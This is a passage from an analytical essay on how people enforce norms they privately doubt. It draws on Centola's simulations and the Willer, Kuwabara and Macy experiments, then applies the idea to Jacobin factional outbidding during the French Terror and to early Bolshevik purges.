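Now take four doubters, each with a conviction of 0.20. They comply when net pressure is above 0.20 and enforce when it is above 0.325. Marc is beside the middle believer and touches all three. Louis is directly above Marc and Jean directly below him, so each of them touches two believers and Marc. Paul is on Marc's far side, where he touches Marc, Louis and Jean but no believer. Suppose they decide in that order:

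| Doubter | Neighbours enforcing the norm | Net pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc | Three believers | 0.375 | Complies and enforces |
| Louis | Two believers and Marc | 0.375 | Complies and enforces |
| Jean | Two believers and Marc | 0.375 | Complies and enforces |
| Paul | Marc, Louis and Jean | 0.375 | Complies and enforces |

Paul now enforces a norm he dislikes because three people who also dislike it are pressing him. If the believers left at this point, he would feel the same pressure.

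Marc could have stopped this if his conviction had been slightly stronger. At 0.30, he would still have complied, but he would have enforced only under pressure above 0.425. Louis and Jean would then have faced pressure of only 0.25, enough to make them comply without enforcing. Paul would have felt no pressure and carried on as before, unless another member had enforced against him.

A believer on his own achieves little because he puts pressure of only 0.125 on each neighbour. That is enough to make about a third of doubters comply with the norm, but none will enforce it, since even a doubter with almost no conviction needs pressure above 0.125 to do so. When two more of a doubter's neighbours enforce the norm than oppose it, about a third of doubters will enforce it too. With three more, about two thirds will.

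### What the simulations found

Centola and colleagues began with five believers and 995 doubters. When every agent could see every other agent, enforcement did not spread, because five believers in a thousand put almost no pressure on anyone. It also did not spread when each agent saw only its eight neighbours and the believers were scattered at random. When the believers were instead placed next to one another, enforcement usually spread across almost the whole population.

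Once everyone enforces a norm, enforcement is stable even if they can all see one another, because nobody wants to be the only person who breaks the norm. But if they can all see one another and nearly everyone ignores the norm, a handful of believers cannot get everyone to enforce it. The same thousand people with the same beliefs can therefore end up with full enforcement or none, depending on whether they were already enforcing the norm and whom they can see.

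Adding believers helped start a cascade only up to a point. In a population where everyone saw everyone, believers could start one once they made up about a third. As their numbers grew further, they saw compliance around them, stopped enforcing and left the remaining doubters alone. In some conditions five believers could start a cascade when 500 could not. The exception was a population divided into a block of believers and a block of doubters, where the believers along the border always had disobedient neighbours and so kept enforcing.

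Connections between distant parts of the network also made cascades rarer. When Centola and colleagues replaced a few local ties with random ones, false enforcement spread no faster. It weakened once they replaced more than about 1 percent of ties and stopped above 10 percent. Rumours and diseases, by contrast, generally spread faster when a few people have contacts far away. Someone who hears a rumour once can pass it on, but a doubter enforces the norm only if several neighbours press him together. In the original grid, two people in the same row with one person between them share three neighbours, who can carry the pressure from one to the other. Replacing local ties breaks up these overlaps. Doubters with random ties also see more of the population, so they can judge more accurately how few people support the norm.

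In another version of the model, doubters who had enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it. Their conversion destroyed the norm instead of securing it. Converts no longer had anything to hide, so they stopped enforcing, which relieved the pressure on the remaining doubters. In the run that Centola and colleagues describe, everyone except the original believers was enforcing the norm by time 80. Enforcement collapsed at about time 560, and by time 600 two thirds of the population refused to comply.

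The collapse depends on the assumption that converts keep the weak convictions they had as doubters. A convert with a conviction of 0.1 would never enforce, because even if all his neighbours broke the norm, 0.1 × 1 is less than the 0.125 needed to enforce. Real converts are sometimes zealous, and a model that gave them stronger convictions might produce a different result. If the assumption holds, though, the harshest members of a faction will often be those with the most to hide, as outbidding would also lead us to expect.

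Some of the other results are more robust. Cascades still occurred when the researchers added as many immovable opponents of the norm as there were believers. They also occurred on irregular grids and on grids of up to 5,000 agents. When the researchers added some randomness to the decisions, a cascade could start without any believers, because a few doubters happened to waver in the same place.

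The model's most useful lesson for revolutionary factions is that a small minority's influence depends on what members can see. In a committee, party cell or school class, which resembles a small neighbourhood in the model, two or three determined people can make their position look like the general one. In the model, so small a minority has much less chance of doing this in an assembly of several hundred, where every member hears the same speeches and watches the same votes. However, Kitts, who studied five vegetarian housing cooperatives in 2003, found that small groups can also give people a truer picture. Members judged support for the dietary rules more accurately where interaction was local, because people admitted their lapses to close friends. The simulated doubters have no friends to confide in. Members of a frightened faction may also have few, but it would take evidence to establish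 how few.

The model also has only one norm, which never becomes stricter, so it explains how an unpopular demand can spread and persist but not why the next demand is harsher. To produce a purity spiral, the model would need a reason for someone to propose a stricter norm each time the current one had spread. The loss of information described in the previous section could be that reason, because once every doubter enforces the existing norm, believers who want to stand apart need something new.

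### The wine, the hoax and the look of sincerity

The simulated doubters enforce the norm because the researchers programmed them to. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested whether real people do the same. They built on experiments Solomon Asch published in 1951, in which participants compared the lengths of lines after several of Asch's assistants had all given the same wrong answer. Participants answered wrongly in 32 percent of these trials, and 74 percent of participants did so at least once. They made almost no mistakes when they judged the lines alone. Unlike Asch, Willer and colleagues also gave participants a chance to punish someone who disagreed with the group.

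In the first experiment, 52 students sat at computers in groups of six and tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. All three came from one bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to cup C. Each participant believed that he was fifth in the order and that his screen showed the others' ratings, which a computer program had generated. The four "tasters" before him rated A high and B low, on average lower than cup C. After he rated the cups, a sixth "taster" disagreed with the first four by giving A and B the same mark.

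Everyone then graded the other tasters' ability. The researchers told a random half of the participants that these grades would be anonymous, and told the rest that the whole group would see them. A participant who had gone along with the majority could mark down the lone dissenter, who had told the truth.

One participant's data were lost in a computer crash. Of the other 51, 27 rated B below the identical A, 13 rated them equally and 11 preferred B. Participants who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter below the others when the group would see their grades, but above the others when the grades were anonymous. Those who hadn't gone along favoured the dissenter in both conditions.

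Some of the 27 probably really preferred A and weren't conforming. Eleven people preferred B despite the majority, which suggests that tastes varied a good deal. This is a limited problem, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the anonymous and public conditions after they had rated the wines. People who really preferred A should have been about equally common in both conditions, and they had no reason to think better of the dissenter just because nobody was watching.

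The second experiment replaced the wine with an unintelligible essay and used 76 students at a different university. The essay came from an article that the physicist Alan Sokal had written in 1996 to test whether an academic journal would publish nonsense. Willer and colleagues attributed it to an invented Harvard philosopher. Sixteen students rated it privately, and their average was 1.56 on a scale where an A counts as 4. The other sixty rated it after seeing four favourable ratings, and their average was 2.73. As in the first experiment, a dissenter then gave a low rating. Students who had praised the essay graded the dissenter below the other raters in public, but gave them all about the same grade anonymously. Students who had not praised it favoured the dissenter, more strongly in public than anonymously.

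A doubter gains by punishing other doubters only if it convinces people that he is sincere. In the third experiment, 45 students read the same essay and then learned about a person who had praised it in a group discussion. Half learned that he had later given a competence score of 8 to someone who agreed with him and 3 to someone who didn't, and the other half learned that he had given both people a 5. The students then guessed what opinion of the essay he had given in a confidential questionnaire before the discussion. They put it at 7.73 out of 10 if he had punished the critic and 6.31 if he hadn't. They also suspected him less of pretending if he had punished the critic, with an average of 3.65 against 5.36 on a seven-point scale. Students who thought the essay was poor were no more suspicious of him than the rest.

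Willer and colleagues suggest that enforcing a norm makes a person look sincere because believers do most of the enforcing in ordinary life. A doubter can therefore pass as a believer by enforcing it too, as long as not too many other doubters do the same. As a remedy, Willer and colleagues propose spreading the idea that zeal is a sign of insecurity, so that it would stop working as evidence of belief. A faction that adopted this idea would then suspect its sincere members for being zealous.

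Willer and colleagues give test statistics rather than standardised effect sizes, so the figures here are rough conversions. The most important result is that going along with the majority made people harder on the dissenter, and more so in public. This accounts for about 5 percent of the otherwise unexplained variation in grades in the wine experiment and about 3 percent in the essay experiment, which are modest effects from small samples. Social pressure had a much larger effect on ratings of the essay, nearly two standard deviations, and punishing the critic raised a person's apparent sincerity by about one standard deviation.

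Participants may also have had a motive other than looking sincere. In the public condition they graded first, and the people they were grading were about to grade them, so they may have been nice to the majority only in the hope of good marks. Participants who had disagreed with the majority had the same incentive and didn't act on it, but they may have thought it was too late. The experiments are convincing evidence that an audience makes conformists harsher towards a dissenter, but weaker evidence of the motive.

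### When private views move too

The people in these experiments treated a dissenter differently depending on who was watching. A group can also become more extreme because its members talk to one another and change their minds. In 1961 James Stoner found that groups chose riskier options than their members had chosen individually. Later researchers found that discussing some topics made people more cautious, so a general taste for risk could not explain the change.

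In *The group as a polarizer of attitudes* (1969), Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French secondary-school students for their opinions of Charles de Gaulle and of Americans. The students answered individually, then discussed the questions until their group agreed, and then answered individually again. They started out favourable to de Gaulle and rather unfavourable to Americans. Discussion made them more favourable to him and more hostile to Americans, and the change persisted when they answered alone. David Myers and George Bishop found something similar in *Discussion Effects on Racial Attitudes* (1970). They sorted American high-school students into groups by how prejudiced they were, and discussion widened the gap between the more and less prejudiced groups.

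Psychologists have two main explanations for group polarization, and the evidence supports both. According to social comparison theory, people like to think that they hold their group's values at least as strongly as the average member. Someone who considers himself firmer than most may discover in discussion that he is only average, and so move further in the approved direction. In several experiments, as the theory predicts, people shifted after learning only where the others stood, without hearing any reasons, though usually by less than after a full discussion.

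The other explanation is that discussion gives people new arguments. Suppose there are six arguments for a harsh measure and three against it, and each committee member knows two of the arguments for and one against. Each starts with one more argument for than against. Once they have shared everything they know, each knows all six arguments for and all three against, a difference of three. All of them are now more convinced, though nobody has pressured them.

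Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur tried to separate the two explanations in 1975. They told all participants what others had chosen, then let some think about possible reasons for those choices while the rest had to write about a different problem. Only those who could think about the reasons shifted, which suggests that learning other people's positions works partly by prompting new arguments. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the research in *Group Polarization* (1986) and concluded that both processes occur, with arguments usually having the larger effect.

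In both social comparison and outbidding, people try to be a little ahead of the others. But a person who changes his opinion because of social comparison wants to live up to his own idea of himself, and he keeps the new opinion when he is alone. Someone outbidding rivals needs an audience and may not have changed his opinion at all.

Many mathematical models of radicalization also assume real changes of belief. *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism* (Chuang and D'Orsogna, 2019) describes a family of models with equations adapted from epidemiology. One divides a population into people who are immune to an ideology, open to it, recently converted or fully fanatical. Those open to it convert at a rate that depends on how many converts and fanatics they meet, much as people catch an infection, and some later recover. In such a model, extremism grows only as fast as extremists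 persuade others. False enforcement, in which doubters punish other doubters, needs hardly any persuasion, so a faction could become uniformly harsh in its behaviour with almost the same number of believers as before.

Members who have been enforcing a norm they dislike could stop supporting it very quickly once they learn that others have doubts. That discovery will not much affect members who have really come to believe in the norm.

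False enforcement can also cause polarization. If nobody on the same committee dares to voice an argument against the measure, each member hears all six arguments in favour but knows only the one objection he thought of himself, so his balance is five instead of three. Doubters who silence one another can therefore become convinced themselves. The simulations suggest that they might then become less eager to enforce, but the polarization experiments give no sign that people become more tolerant as their views become more extreme. Researchers would need to follow the same group for much longer than a laboratory session to find out which tendency is stronger.

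### From students to people in danger

A low mark for wine tasting is a trivial punishment, and the participants who gave it were strangers who expected little contact beyond a group discussion afterwards. Willer and colleagues point out that people may enforce norms more readily in religious, military or professional groups whose approval they depend on. They also point out that participants gave up nothing by enforcing, and that fewer would probably have done it if it had required a sacrifice.

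Danger can therefore make doubters either more or less likely to enforce, as the simulation illustrates. Suppose that fear makes every enforcing neighbour count double. A single believer now puts pressure of 0.25 on each neighbour, enough to make about a third of doubters enforce, where before he could make none. But denouncing a comrade who may be shot is also much harder than giving someone a bad grade. If the burden of enforcing also doubles, from 0.125 to 0.25, the lone believer again fails to make anyone enforce. Experiments with students cannot settle whether a doubter's fear for himself outweighs his reluctance to harm someone else, and the outcome depends on which is stronger.

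People also resist when they are sure of the truth and have little to fear. In a pilot version of the wine experiment with 18 participants, the simulated majority praised a cup of wine tainted with vinegar and criticised an untainted one. The participants still rated the untainted wine higher, at 3.83 against 2.78. Members of revolutionary factions often had to judge much less certain matters, such as whether a colleague was secretly working for the enemy. Someone unsure whether an accused man is guilty can join the accusation without feeling that he is lying. If the threat is severe enough, people may support even what they know to be false, but the experiments did not test this.

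The dissenter's low status may also have made him easier to punish. The essay experiment presented him on screen as a first-year student with mediocre grades who had never studied philosophy. His status was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain why participants treated him differently in public. But the experiment doesn't show whether they would have punished a respected colleague or a leader.

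Willer and colleagues begin with a case in which the danger was real. In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at his settlement in Guyana, most of them after drinking poison. One member, Christine Miller, argued against the mass suicide in front of the congregation, and other members shouted her down. Jones had previously held drills in which people drank without knowing whether the cup contained poison, so members had practice in going along. Those who shouted at Miller may have been convinced or may have been hiding their own doubts, but nobody can now find out because nearly all of them died within hours.

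The experiments cannot show how common false enforcement was among Jacobins, Bolsheviks or Red Guards, but they give historians a reason not to treat a man's severity towards waverers as proof that he had no doubts himself. Where the same body voted on similar questions by secret ballot and by open declaration, historians can also make a rough version of the laboratory comparison between anonymous and public grades. If the open votes were much harsher, that would suggest that some members were harsher because others were watching.

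## The Jacobins: rivals with no one to settle their claims

In a stable political system, accepted standards limit what a politician can demand, and institutions settle the disputes that remain. Gueniffey argues that France lost both in 1789. Royal authority collapsed, and politicians began to claim the right to govern in the name of "the revolution", a vague promise of liberty and happiness that nobody had the authority to define.

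Whenever one politician said what the revolution was for, a rival could offer a more radical definition, and no court or constitution could decide between them. As Gueniffey puts it, in a revolution one is always somebody's moderate. Legitimacy went to whoever held the most radical position, and he kept it only until a rival took a more radical one.

He built on two earlier historians. Augustin Cochin, who died in the First World War, studied the literary societies and Masonic lodges in the years before 1789. Their members debated public questions without having to act on the answers, so an opinion succeeded if the other members approved of it, whether or not it would have worked. Dissenters drifted away or were excluded, and a small core of organisers managed the rest. Cochin thought the revolutionary clubs had inherited this way of reaching agreement. Higonnet (2006), in *Terror, Trauma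 and the 'Young Marx' Explanation of Jacobin Politics*, finds it difficult to follow him with much confidence.

François Furet revived Cochin's work in the 1970s. In his account, the king's loss of authority left power vacant, and politicians competed to speak for the people because no institution could show who really did. Furet also gave ideas a large role, and Higonnet quotes his view that the Terror was "a demand based on political conviction or beliefs" before it was a set of institutions.

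Gueniffey accepts the vacancy and the competition, but considers ideology the least useful factor in explaining the Terror. The Jacobins had no common doctrine or party discipline. In the summer of 1794, while the Revolutionary Tribunal condemned "enemies of the people" after mock trials, the Convention was still passing laws based on the principles of 1789 to protect the rights of ordinary litigants. According to *A historiografia do (T)terror na Revolução Francesa* (Carvalho, 2025), only about 800 of some 6,000 popular societies were directly affiliated with the Paris club, and three members of the Committee of Public Safety did not belong to the club. A shared Jacobin programme is therefore an unlikely cause of the Terror, although people can hold the same convictions without belonging to the same party.

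Gueniffey compares the competition to war as the Prussian theorist Clausewitz described it, in which each side's violence forces the other to match it. In practice, something nearly always restrains a war, and sometimes a revolution. He thinks nothing will restrain a revolution when three conditions hold together:

- The opposing parties' aims are so incompatible that they cannot compromise.
- The social contract has broken down, so that rivals settle their disputes by force instead of law.
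- Power remains vacant for a long time, which gives even marginal groups a chance to take it.

The insurrection of 10 August 1792 overthrew the monarchy and, with it, a constitution less than a year old. Gueniffey argues that no constitution was safe after this, because whoever claimed to speak for the people could overthrow it on the same grounds. The Convention adopted a new one in 1793 but shelved it for the duration of the war. If he is right, rivals should have been freest to outbid one another from that August until somebody had firmly taken power.

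### From the king's trial to the fall of the Girondins

The Convention tried Louis XVI that winter. Jean-Paul Marat, a radical journalist and deputy, asked that the deputies vote on the king's death aloud and one at a time, and that the Convention publish the list, so that the country would know the traitors among them. In January 1793 each deputy voted from the rostrum in front of his colleagues and a crowded public gallery. The Mountain demanded immediate death. Many Girondins had wanted to refer the sentence to the voters, but the Convention refused.

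Hardly anyone denied that the king was guilty, but the deputies split over the penalty. Of the 721 who voted, 361 chose death without conditions, 26 chose death but asked the Convention to consider a delay, and 334 chose a lesser or conditional penalty. A deputy who voted for mercy risked a reputation as a royalist, in a city where more than a thousand prisoners had been murdered the previous September. Nearly half accepted that risk, so either pressure from the gallery was still fairly weak or many deputies cared more about their consciences or their constituents.

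A vote for death was dangerous as well. On the eve of the execution, a former royal guard murdered the deputy Le Peletier for his vote, and in 1816 the restored monarchy banished most of the surviving regicides. Because an uncommitted deputy had good reason not to vote for death, the vote should have been convincing proof of loyalty, but it did not remain so for long. Pierre Vergniaud, the Girondins' best speaker, voted for death, and the Mountain later faulted him and his friends for the proposal to consult the voters.

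The quarrel between the two groups was already old. Jacques-Pierre Brissot, a leading Girondin, and Robespierre had been calling each other conspirators since the spring of 1792. In *Comment vint la Terreur*, Jourdan (2016) quotes Dominique Garat, a minister who knew both sides and thought the accusations may have begun as hateful suspicions or mere insults but ended as deep conviction. If he was right, both rivalry and sincerity help explain the accusations, because men who had attacked each other for advantage came to believe what they said.

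The Girondins took part in the outbidding too. Carvalho points out that the Revolutionary Tribunal, the surveillance committees and the Committee of Public Safety were all created while they led the Convention. In April 1793 they sent Marat before the new tribunal. It acquitted him, but they had shown that one group of deputies could put another on trial for its politics.

The Paris sections, the city's neighbourhood assemblies, made the higher bid by demanding that the Convention expel the leading Girondins. Jourdan describes the pressure on the uncommitted deputies of the Plain to choose a side. On 2 June armed men from the sections surrounded the hall, and the Convention voted to arrest the men they had named. Moderates had reason to fear for their safety even inside the hall. Gueniffey recounts that Louis Legendre, a deputy and former butcher, tried to drag his colleague Lanjuinais from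 the rostrum that year and threatened to stun him like an ox.

The crowds mostly relied on intimidation. The historian Micah Alpaugh, whose work Jourdan reviews, examined 754 demonstrations in Paris between 1787 and 1795 and classed 666 as peaceful. The protests that led up to the insurrection caused no violence. Arrest did not at first mean death. The Convention left many of the Girondins under guard in their own homes, and several escaped.

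Demand for a trial of the arrested Girondins grew after Charlotte Corday, who sympathised with them, murdered Marat in July. Hébert was among those who insisted on it. Jourdan thinks the Convention would have preferred to forget the prisoners, but it could count only on popular support. Amar presented the indictment in October, and at the end of the month twenty-one of them went to the guillotine.

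Robespierre persuaded the Convention not to try the dozens of other deputies who had signed a protest against the arrests. In March 1794, Hébert accused Amar of sparing these deputies. Amar's position had not changed since he prosecuted the leading Girondins five months earlier, but the standard expected of him had risen, and that prosecution no longer protected him from a charge of softness.

### Why the highest bidders died too

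Hébert's fall shows that the most radical position did not always confer legitimacy. He and his allies had supported the campaign to close the churches in the autumn of 1793, and in March 1794 they called for a new insurrection. Their audience was the Cordeliers Club and, more widely, the Paris sections. The government sent them to the guillotine on 24 March (World History Encyclopedia, *Reign of Terror*).

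Gueniffey attributes this to a change in Robespierre's tactics. Until that spring, Robespierre had taken care never to fall far behind the most extreme group. But the Hébertists had attacked him personally, as well as religion, which he thought a society needed. With Danton's help he stopped the antireligious processions. He then used Danton and Hébert against each other and had both killed.

This explanation is plausible, but it limits the theory. Robespierre could punish the highest bidder only because the government had become strong enough to survive the accusation that it was too moderate. A decree of 4 December 1793 had increased the powers of the executive, and when the Cordeliers called for an insurrection, Paris did not follow them. Gueniffey's third condition, a prolonged vacancy of power, no longer held. Some of the recent historians whom Carvalho surveys interpret the fierce speeches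 of Robespierre and his ally Saint-Just as an effort to control the Paris militants, who wanted harsher action, by taking the initiative away from them.

Danton's friends, unlike the Hébertists, wanted to relax the Terror. Camille Desmoulins, a journalist and deputy, had proposed a committee of clemency in his newspaper. The governing committees had just executed Hébert for going too far, and if they had then spared Danton's group, they could have been accused of being under the moderates' control. They had Danton and Desmoulins executed on 5 April, twelve days after the Hébertists.

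Here the audience was the Convention, which had to give up its own members. On 31 March Legendre, who had threatened the moderate Lanjuinais less than a year earlier, asked his colleagues to let his friend Danton speak in his own defence before they sent him to the tribunal. Robespierre replied that anyone who trembled at that moment was guilty. Legendre now needed to prove that he wasn't a moderate himself, and he backed down.

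Friendship had become a reason for suspicion. *De la vertu en politique* (Jourdan 2014), a review of Marisa Linton's book *Choosing Terror*, describes a standard under which a true patriot had to be ready to sacrifice his own life and the lives of those close to him. Desmoulins had been at school with Robespierre, so giving him up signalled Robespierre's commitment through a personal sacrifice that denouncing an unknown priest would not have required.

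There are less cynical explanations. Jourdan believes that most members of the two governing committees sincerely thought it would be suicide to end revolutionary government just when it was beginning to win. The socialist historian Jean Jaurès, whom Higonnet quotes, compared the Revolution in those months to a monstrous cannon whose crew could not risk quarrelling, and wrote that death restored order among the gunners. A committee member who thought like this would have voted the same way as one who was merely afraid of looking soft, so it is impossible to tell them apart by their votes alone.

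The deaths of both groups count against the simplest version of outbidding. If severity had been enough to keep a faction safe, the Hébertists would have outlived the Dantonists. By April 1794 the safest position was whatever the committees held at the time, and a deputy could die for going beyond it as well as for falling short. He therefore had a reason to watch the government closely and much less reason to outdo it.

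### The law of 22 Prairial

The harshest measure came after the main rivals were dead. On 10 June 1794 (22 Prairial in the revolutionary calendar), Georges Couthon presented a law on behalf of the Committee of Public Safety that denied defendants counsel and left the Revolutionary Tribunal a choice between acquittal and death. According to Gueniffey, the law also concentrated political trials in Paris and removed the deputies' immunity. He thinks its main purpose was to let Robespierre eliminate any opposition in the Convention.

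The deputies understood the danger, and the next day they passed a clause reserving to the Convention the right to decide on prosecutions of its own members. Couthon and Robespierre attacked the clause a day later, and the Convention gave way. A deputy who kept objecting would have risked prosecution himself.

It is difficult to say whom the Committee was outbidding, since no rival group was demanding a harsher law. Some historians trace the law to attempts in May to assassinate Robespierre and his colleague Collot d'Herbois. Jourdan objects that the government had planned the law since the end of 1793, and that a month before the law Robespierre had already set up a commission at Orange, in the south, that judged without a jury. She thinks the attempts only hastened the law.

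Gueniffey's list of turning points stops before the law of 22 Prairial. He finds the same three ingredients each time the Terror intensified in late summer 1792, spring 1793 and autumn 1793: real setbacks that spread fear, popular pressure to eliminate the danger by violence, and politicians who exploited both to gain on their rivals. In June 1794, the military position was improving and the government had executed or silenced the leaders of the popular movement, so only the politicians' calculation remained. The law is therefore better described as an order from above than as a result of outbidding.

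He also doubts that "terror" is the right word for the law. By his definition, terror needs three parties: someone who inflicts violence, a victim, and a wider public that the spectacle is meant to frighten into obedience. He thinks the law went beyond terror and was closer to extermination, because it aimed to eliminate a whole category of people.

### Where and when people died

Most of the people the revolutionary courts condemned had nothing to do with the deputies' quarrels. In 1935 the American historian Donald Greer counted 16,594 death sentences. *Contabilità numerica delle vittime e recenti definizioni del Terrore*, a collection of extracts from his work and that of later historians, shows how closely the death sentences followed the civil war. About three quarters of the condemned had taken up arms against the Republic. A decree of March 1793, which outlawed rebels after a rising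 in the Vendée in western France, led to more executions than all the other repressive laws combined.

The location of the executions also suggests a link to the civil war. Far more took place in areas of revolt, in the west and around cities such as Lyon that had rejected the Convention's authority, than elsewhere. More than a third of departments had fewer than ten, and six had none. Paris accounted for about 2,600, or 16 percent. Greer's count omits some 20,000 people who died in prison or whom soldiers and officials killed without trial. It also omits most of the Vendée's dead, who numbered around 170,000 by recent estimates. Including these deaths would tie the total even more closely to the civil war.

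The timing is harder to interpret. Executions nationwide peaked in December 1793 and January 1794, with nearly 7,000 over the two months. By then the major risings had collapsed or were on the defensive, which would normally count against danger as the cause. But a government can try rebels only after catching them, so victory in a civil war tends to bring a wave of executions even if nobody is competing to look loyal.

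Paris had a later peak. Julia Douthwaite, an American scholar whose figures appear in the same collection, counted 377 people condemned in the capital in the five months to the end of March 1794, or about 75 a month, and 2,229 in the next four, or more than 550 a month. Between 14 June and 27 July, the guillotine killed at least 1,356 people in Paris, about thirty-one a day. During those weeks, on 26 June, the French won the battle of Fleurus, which opened the way into Belgium.

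Carvalho notes that political death sentences peaked after the country was out of military danger. This is a serious problem for the explanation the historian Alphonse Aulard gave at the end of the nineteenth century, that the Terror was a rational response to the military situation. Even Jaurès, who defended Danton's execution on similar grounds, allowed that Robespierre might have been wrong to continue the Terror after the French victory at Fleurus.

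Executions in Paris peaked partly because the government was moving prisoners from the provinces to the capital, where the tribunal killed people who might otherwise have died elsewhere. This can't be the whole explanation, because executions across France also rose again that summer after falling from February to May. Immediate danger may help explain the law of 22 Prairial, which the Convention passed sixteen days before Fleurus, when nobody could be sure of victory. But it can't explain why executions continued at a terrible rate for a month after the battle. Rivalry is one possible explanation, but full prisons and a tribunal with almost no procedure left could have kept the numbers high without it.

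There is some evidence that rivalry mattered outside Paris. The historian Timothy Tackett, in an extract in *Contabilità numerica*, finds that the severity of the terror varied by region, depending on the attitudes of the deputies sent there on mission and on whether local factions hated each other or cooperated. Jean-Clément Martin denies that there was a "system" of terror at all. In Carvalho's summary, Martin argues that no group had a monopoly on state violence, that each claimed to act for the Revolution and the people, and that committees, generals and travelling deputies all applied terror as they understood it. Although Martin rejects the idea of a single Terror, the situation he describes looks much like Gueniffey's vacant power. In reply to historians who share Martin's view, David Bell argues that persecution can form a coherent process without being systematic.

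### Fear of the enemy and fear of one another

Tackett sees fear as the driving force. He used the letters and diaries of more than seventy contemporaries, and Jourdan summarises his view of the "terrorists" as terrified men. They had many reasons to be afraid by the summer of 1793. The king had tried to flee, General Dumouriez had gone over to the Austrians, the west and several large cities were in revolt, food was short and Toulon surrendered to the British. Tackett also mentions the revolutionaries' determination to finish what they had started and their intolerance of people who stood in the way.

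The private sources are his strongest evidence. A politician who fakes alarm to impress an audience has little reason to do so in a letter to his wife, so if the letters are full of talk about conspiracies, the fear was probably genuine. That makes it unlikely that the talk of plots was mainly for show, but it doesn't rule out outbidding, since a frightened man can also see an advantage in sounding more frightened than his rival.

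Jourdan objects that fear was present from July 1789, so it does not explain why the killing increased when it did. She writes that the repression of counter-revolutionaries is understandable, and that the real problem is the fate of old friends and fellow republicans. She thinks hatred had replaced fear by the time the factions destroyed one another, and that Tackett neglects ambition, revenge and greed.

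Marisa Linton, who has studied this problem most closely, separates what she calls the "politicians' terror", which revolutionary leaders inflicted on one another, from the rest of the violence. Its victims were few compared with the dead of the Vendée, but they included most of the Revolution's best-known figures. Her book follows the leaders as individuals, and Reviews in History describes it as firmly opposed to any account in which they simply acted out social or ideological formulas.

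*Terror and Politics* argues that Jacobin leaders had to maintain a public identity as "men of virtue" or risk destruction. Colleagues judged a man's virtue by his friends, money and manner, so almost anything could count against him. Paul Barras, a deputy who survived, said that people in those years sent others to the guillotine for fear of being sent there themselves.

Linton's and Gueniffey's accounts overlap but differ on motive. Gueniffey's revolutionaries outdo one another to gain power, whereas Linton's do so to stay alive. The harshest men should have been those with a real chance of leading if ambition was the main motive, and those under suspicion if it was fear. Legendre's retreat over Danton fits fear better, as does Chabot's promise to remain a Jacobin until death. Hébert's attack on Amar looks more like ambition, though by March 1794 he had enough enemies that he may also have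 been acting from fear.

Whichever motive prevailed, some evidence suggests that speakers adjusted to their audience. Jourdan (2013), in *Les discours de la terreur à l'époque révolutionnaire (1776–1798)*, reports that Robespierre used more moderate language in the Convention than at the Jacobin Club. A man competing for the club's trust would do this, but so would a good lawyer, and Robespierre, like a majority of the revolutionaries, had legal training.

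### Did the radicals cause the war?

Gueniffey's most ambitious reply to the argument from circumstances is that the revolutionaries created the circumstances themselves. In his book of 2000, he writes that the radicalization of revolutionary politics produced both the war and the Terror. In his later, more detailed account, Brissot and his allies wanted to bring down the monarchy after the king's failed flight in June 1791, and they expected the country to blame Louis for the defeats that a war would bring. They began with a campaign against enemies at home and obtained emergency laws against émigré nobles and against priests who refused an oath to the constitution. The laws then served as proof of a conspiracy, on the assumption that nobody would legislate against enemies who did not exist. After France declared war on Austria in April 1792, the alleged conspirators could also be accused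 of working with a foreign enemy.

He is right that the Revolution helped bring about the war, since France declared it and domestic politics had much to do with the decision. But a plan to discredit the king is not quite the same as a contest over who is most severe, and not all of the most radical politicians supported the war. Robespierre argued against it at the Jacobin Club, where it was popular. Louis formally proposed the declaration himself, hoping that a French defeat would restore his power. Because the king and his enemies wanted the same war for opposite reasons, outbidding among revolutionaries can be only part of the explanation.

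The origin of a danger also does not determine how people react to it. By July 1793 foreign troops had entered France in the north-east, south-east and south-west, and the deputies had reason to fear them even if some had voted for the war. The Vendée rose against conscription, which the war had made necessary, and its inhabitants had older grievances over the Church. Further outbidding in Paris is not needed to explain the invasion, the deputies' fear or the revolt.

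The revolts in the cities support Gueniffey's argument better. Jourdan writes that the fall of the Girondins pushed discontented departments to organise against the capital. The Convention's forces later executed about 1,800 people in Lyon and 800 in Toulon. A struggle between factions had therefore helped to produce a danger that justified harsher measures. But rivalry in the Convention was not the only cause, because opponents of the Jacobins had seized Lyon a few days before the Girondins fell.

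Gueniffey has moved towards this more modest position. In his book, he denied that outside opposition or internal obstacles explained the radicalization. In an article published three years later, he said only that they do not explain it by themselves, and concluded that terror and circumstances aggravated each other. By 2018, he was listing four events that played a special part in the violence: the oath imposed on the clergy, the king's flight, the declaration of war, and the decision of the first assembly's deputies in May 1791 to bar themselves from the next one. He finds that last decision almost incomprehensible, but it makes more sense as a display of virtue. Robespierre proposed it, and deputies who gave up their seats could hardly be accused of ambition.

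Jourdan accuses Gueniffey of contradicting himself by treating terror as both inseparable from all revolutions and inherent in the French one from 1789. The two claims are compatible if France is one case among many. But a process common to all revolutions cannot explain why some are so much deadlier than others. To explain that, Gueniffey has to rely on the French conditions he had wanted to make secondary.

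His later version, in which rivalry and danger intensify each other, is more convincing but harder to test, since almost any rise in violence would fit it. The evidence for outbidding is strongest for the year or so after the king's trial, when the Paris militants kept raising their demands and men like Amar found that their earlier severity no longer protected them. It is much weaker for the mass executions in the west, and for the summer of 1794, when the government had no rival left to outbid.

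On 26 July 1794 Robespierre told the Convention that some of its members were still traitors but refused to name them, so many deputies had reason to fear he meant them. They had him arrested the next day and guillotined on 28 July.

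## The Bolsheviks: officials proving vigilance to their superiors

A Soviet official in the 1930s answered to his superior, who answered to someone higher, and so on up to Stalin. He had no one outside this hierarchy to appeal to, whereas a Jacobin who lost his club's trust could still appeal to the Convention or the Paris sections. The Soviet official therefore had to work out what his superiors wanted and show that he was doing it.

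### The purge as a routine

Before 1936 a party purge was an unpleasant but ordinary event. The Bolsheviks called it a *chistka*, or cleaning, and after the first general purge in 1921 they held another every few years. Each member told a commission his life story, usually at a meeting, and answered questions from the room. The commissions expelled people for corruption, drunkenness, careerism or lying about their class origins, and sometimes for mere passivity. An expelled member lost his party card and often his career, but seldom went to prison.

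Between purges, members practised "self-criticism", which meant admitting their own mistakes and pointing out other people's. One such mistake was failing to notice that a colleague was dishonest or hostile, known as insufficient vigilance. This charge became much more serious after Kirov's murder in December 1934, when the leadership concluded that enemies were hiding inside the party.

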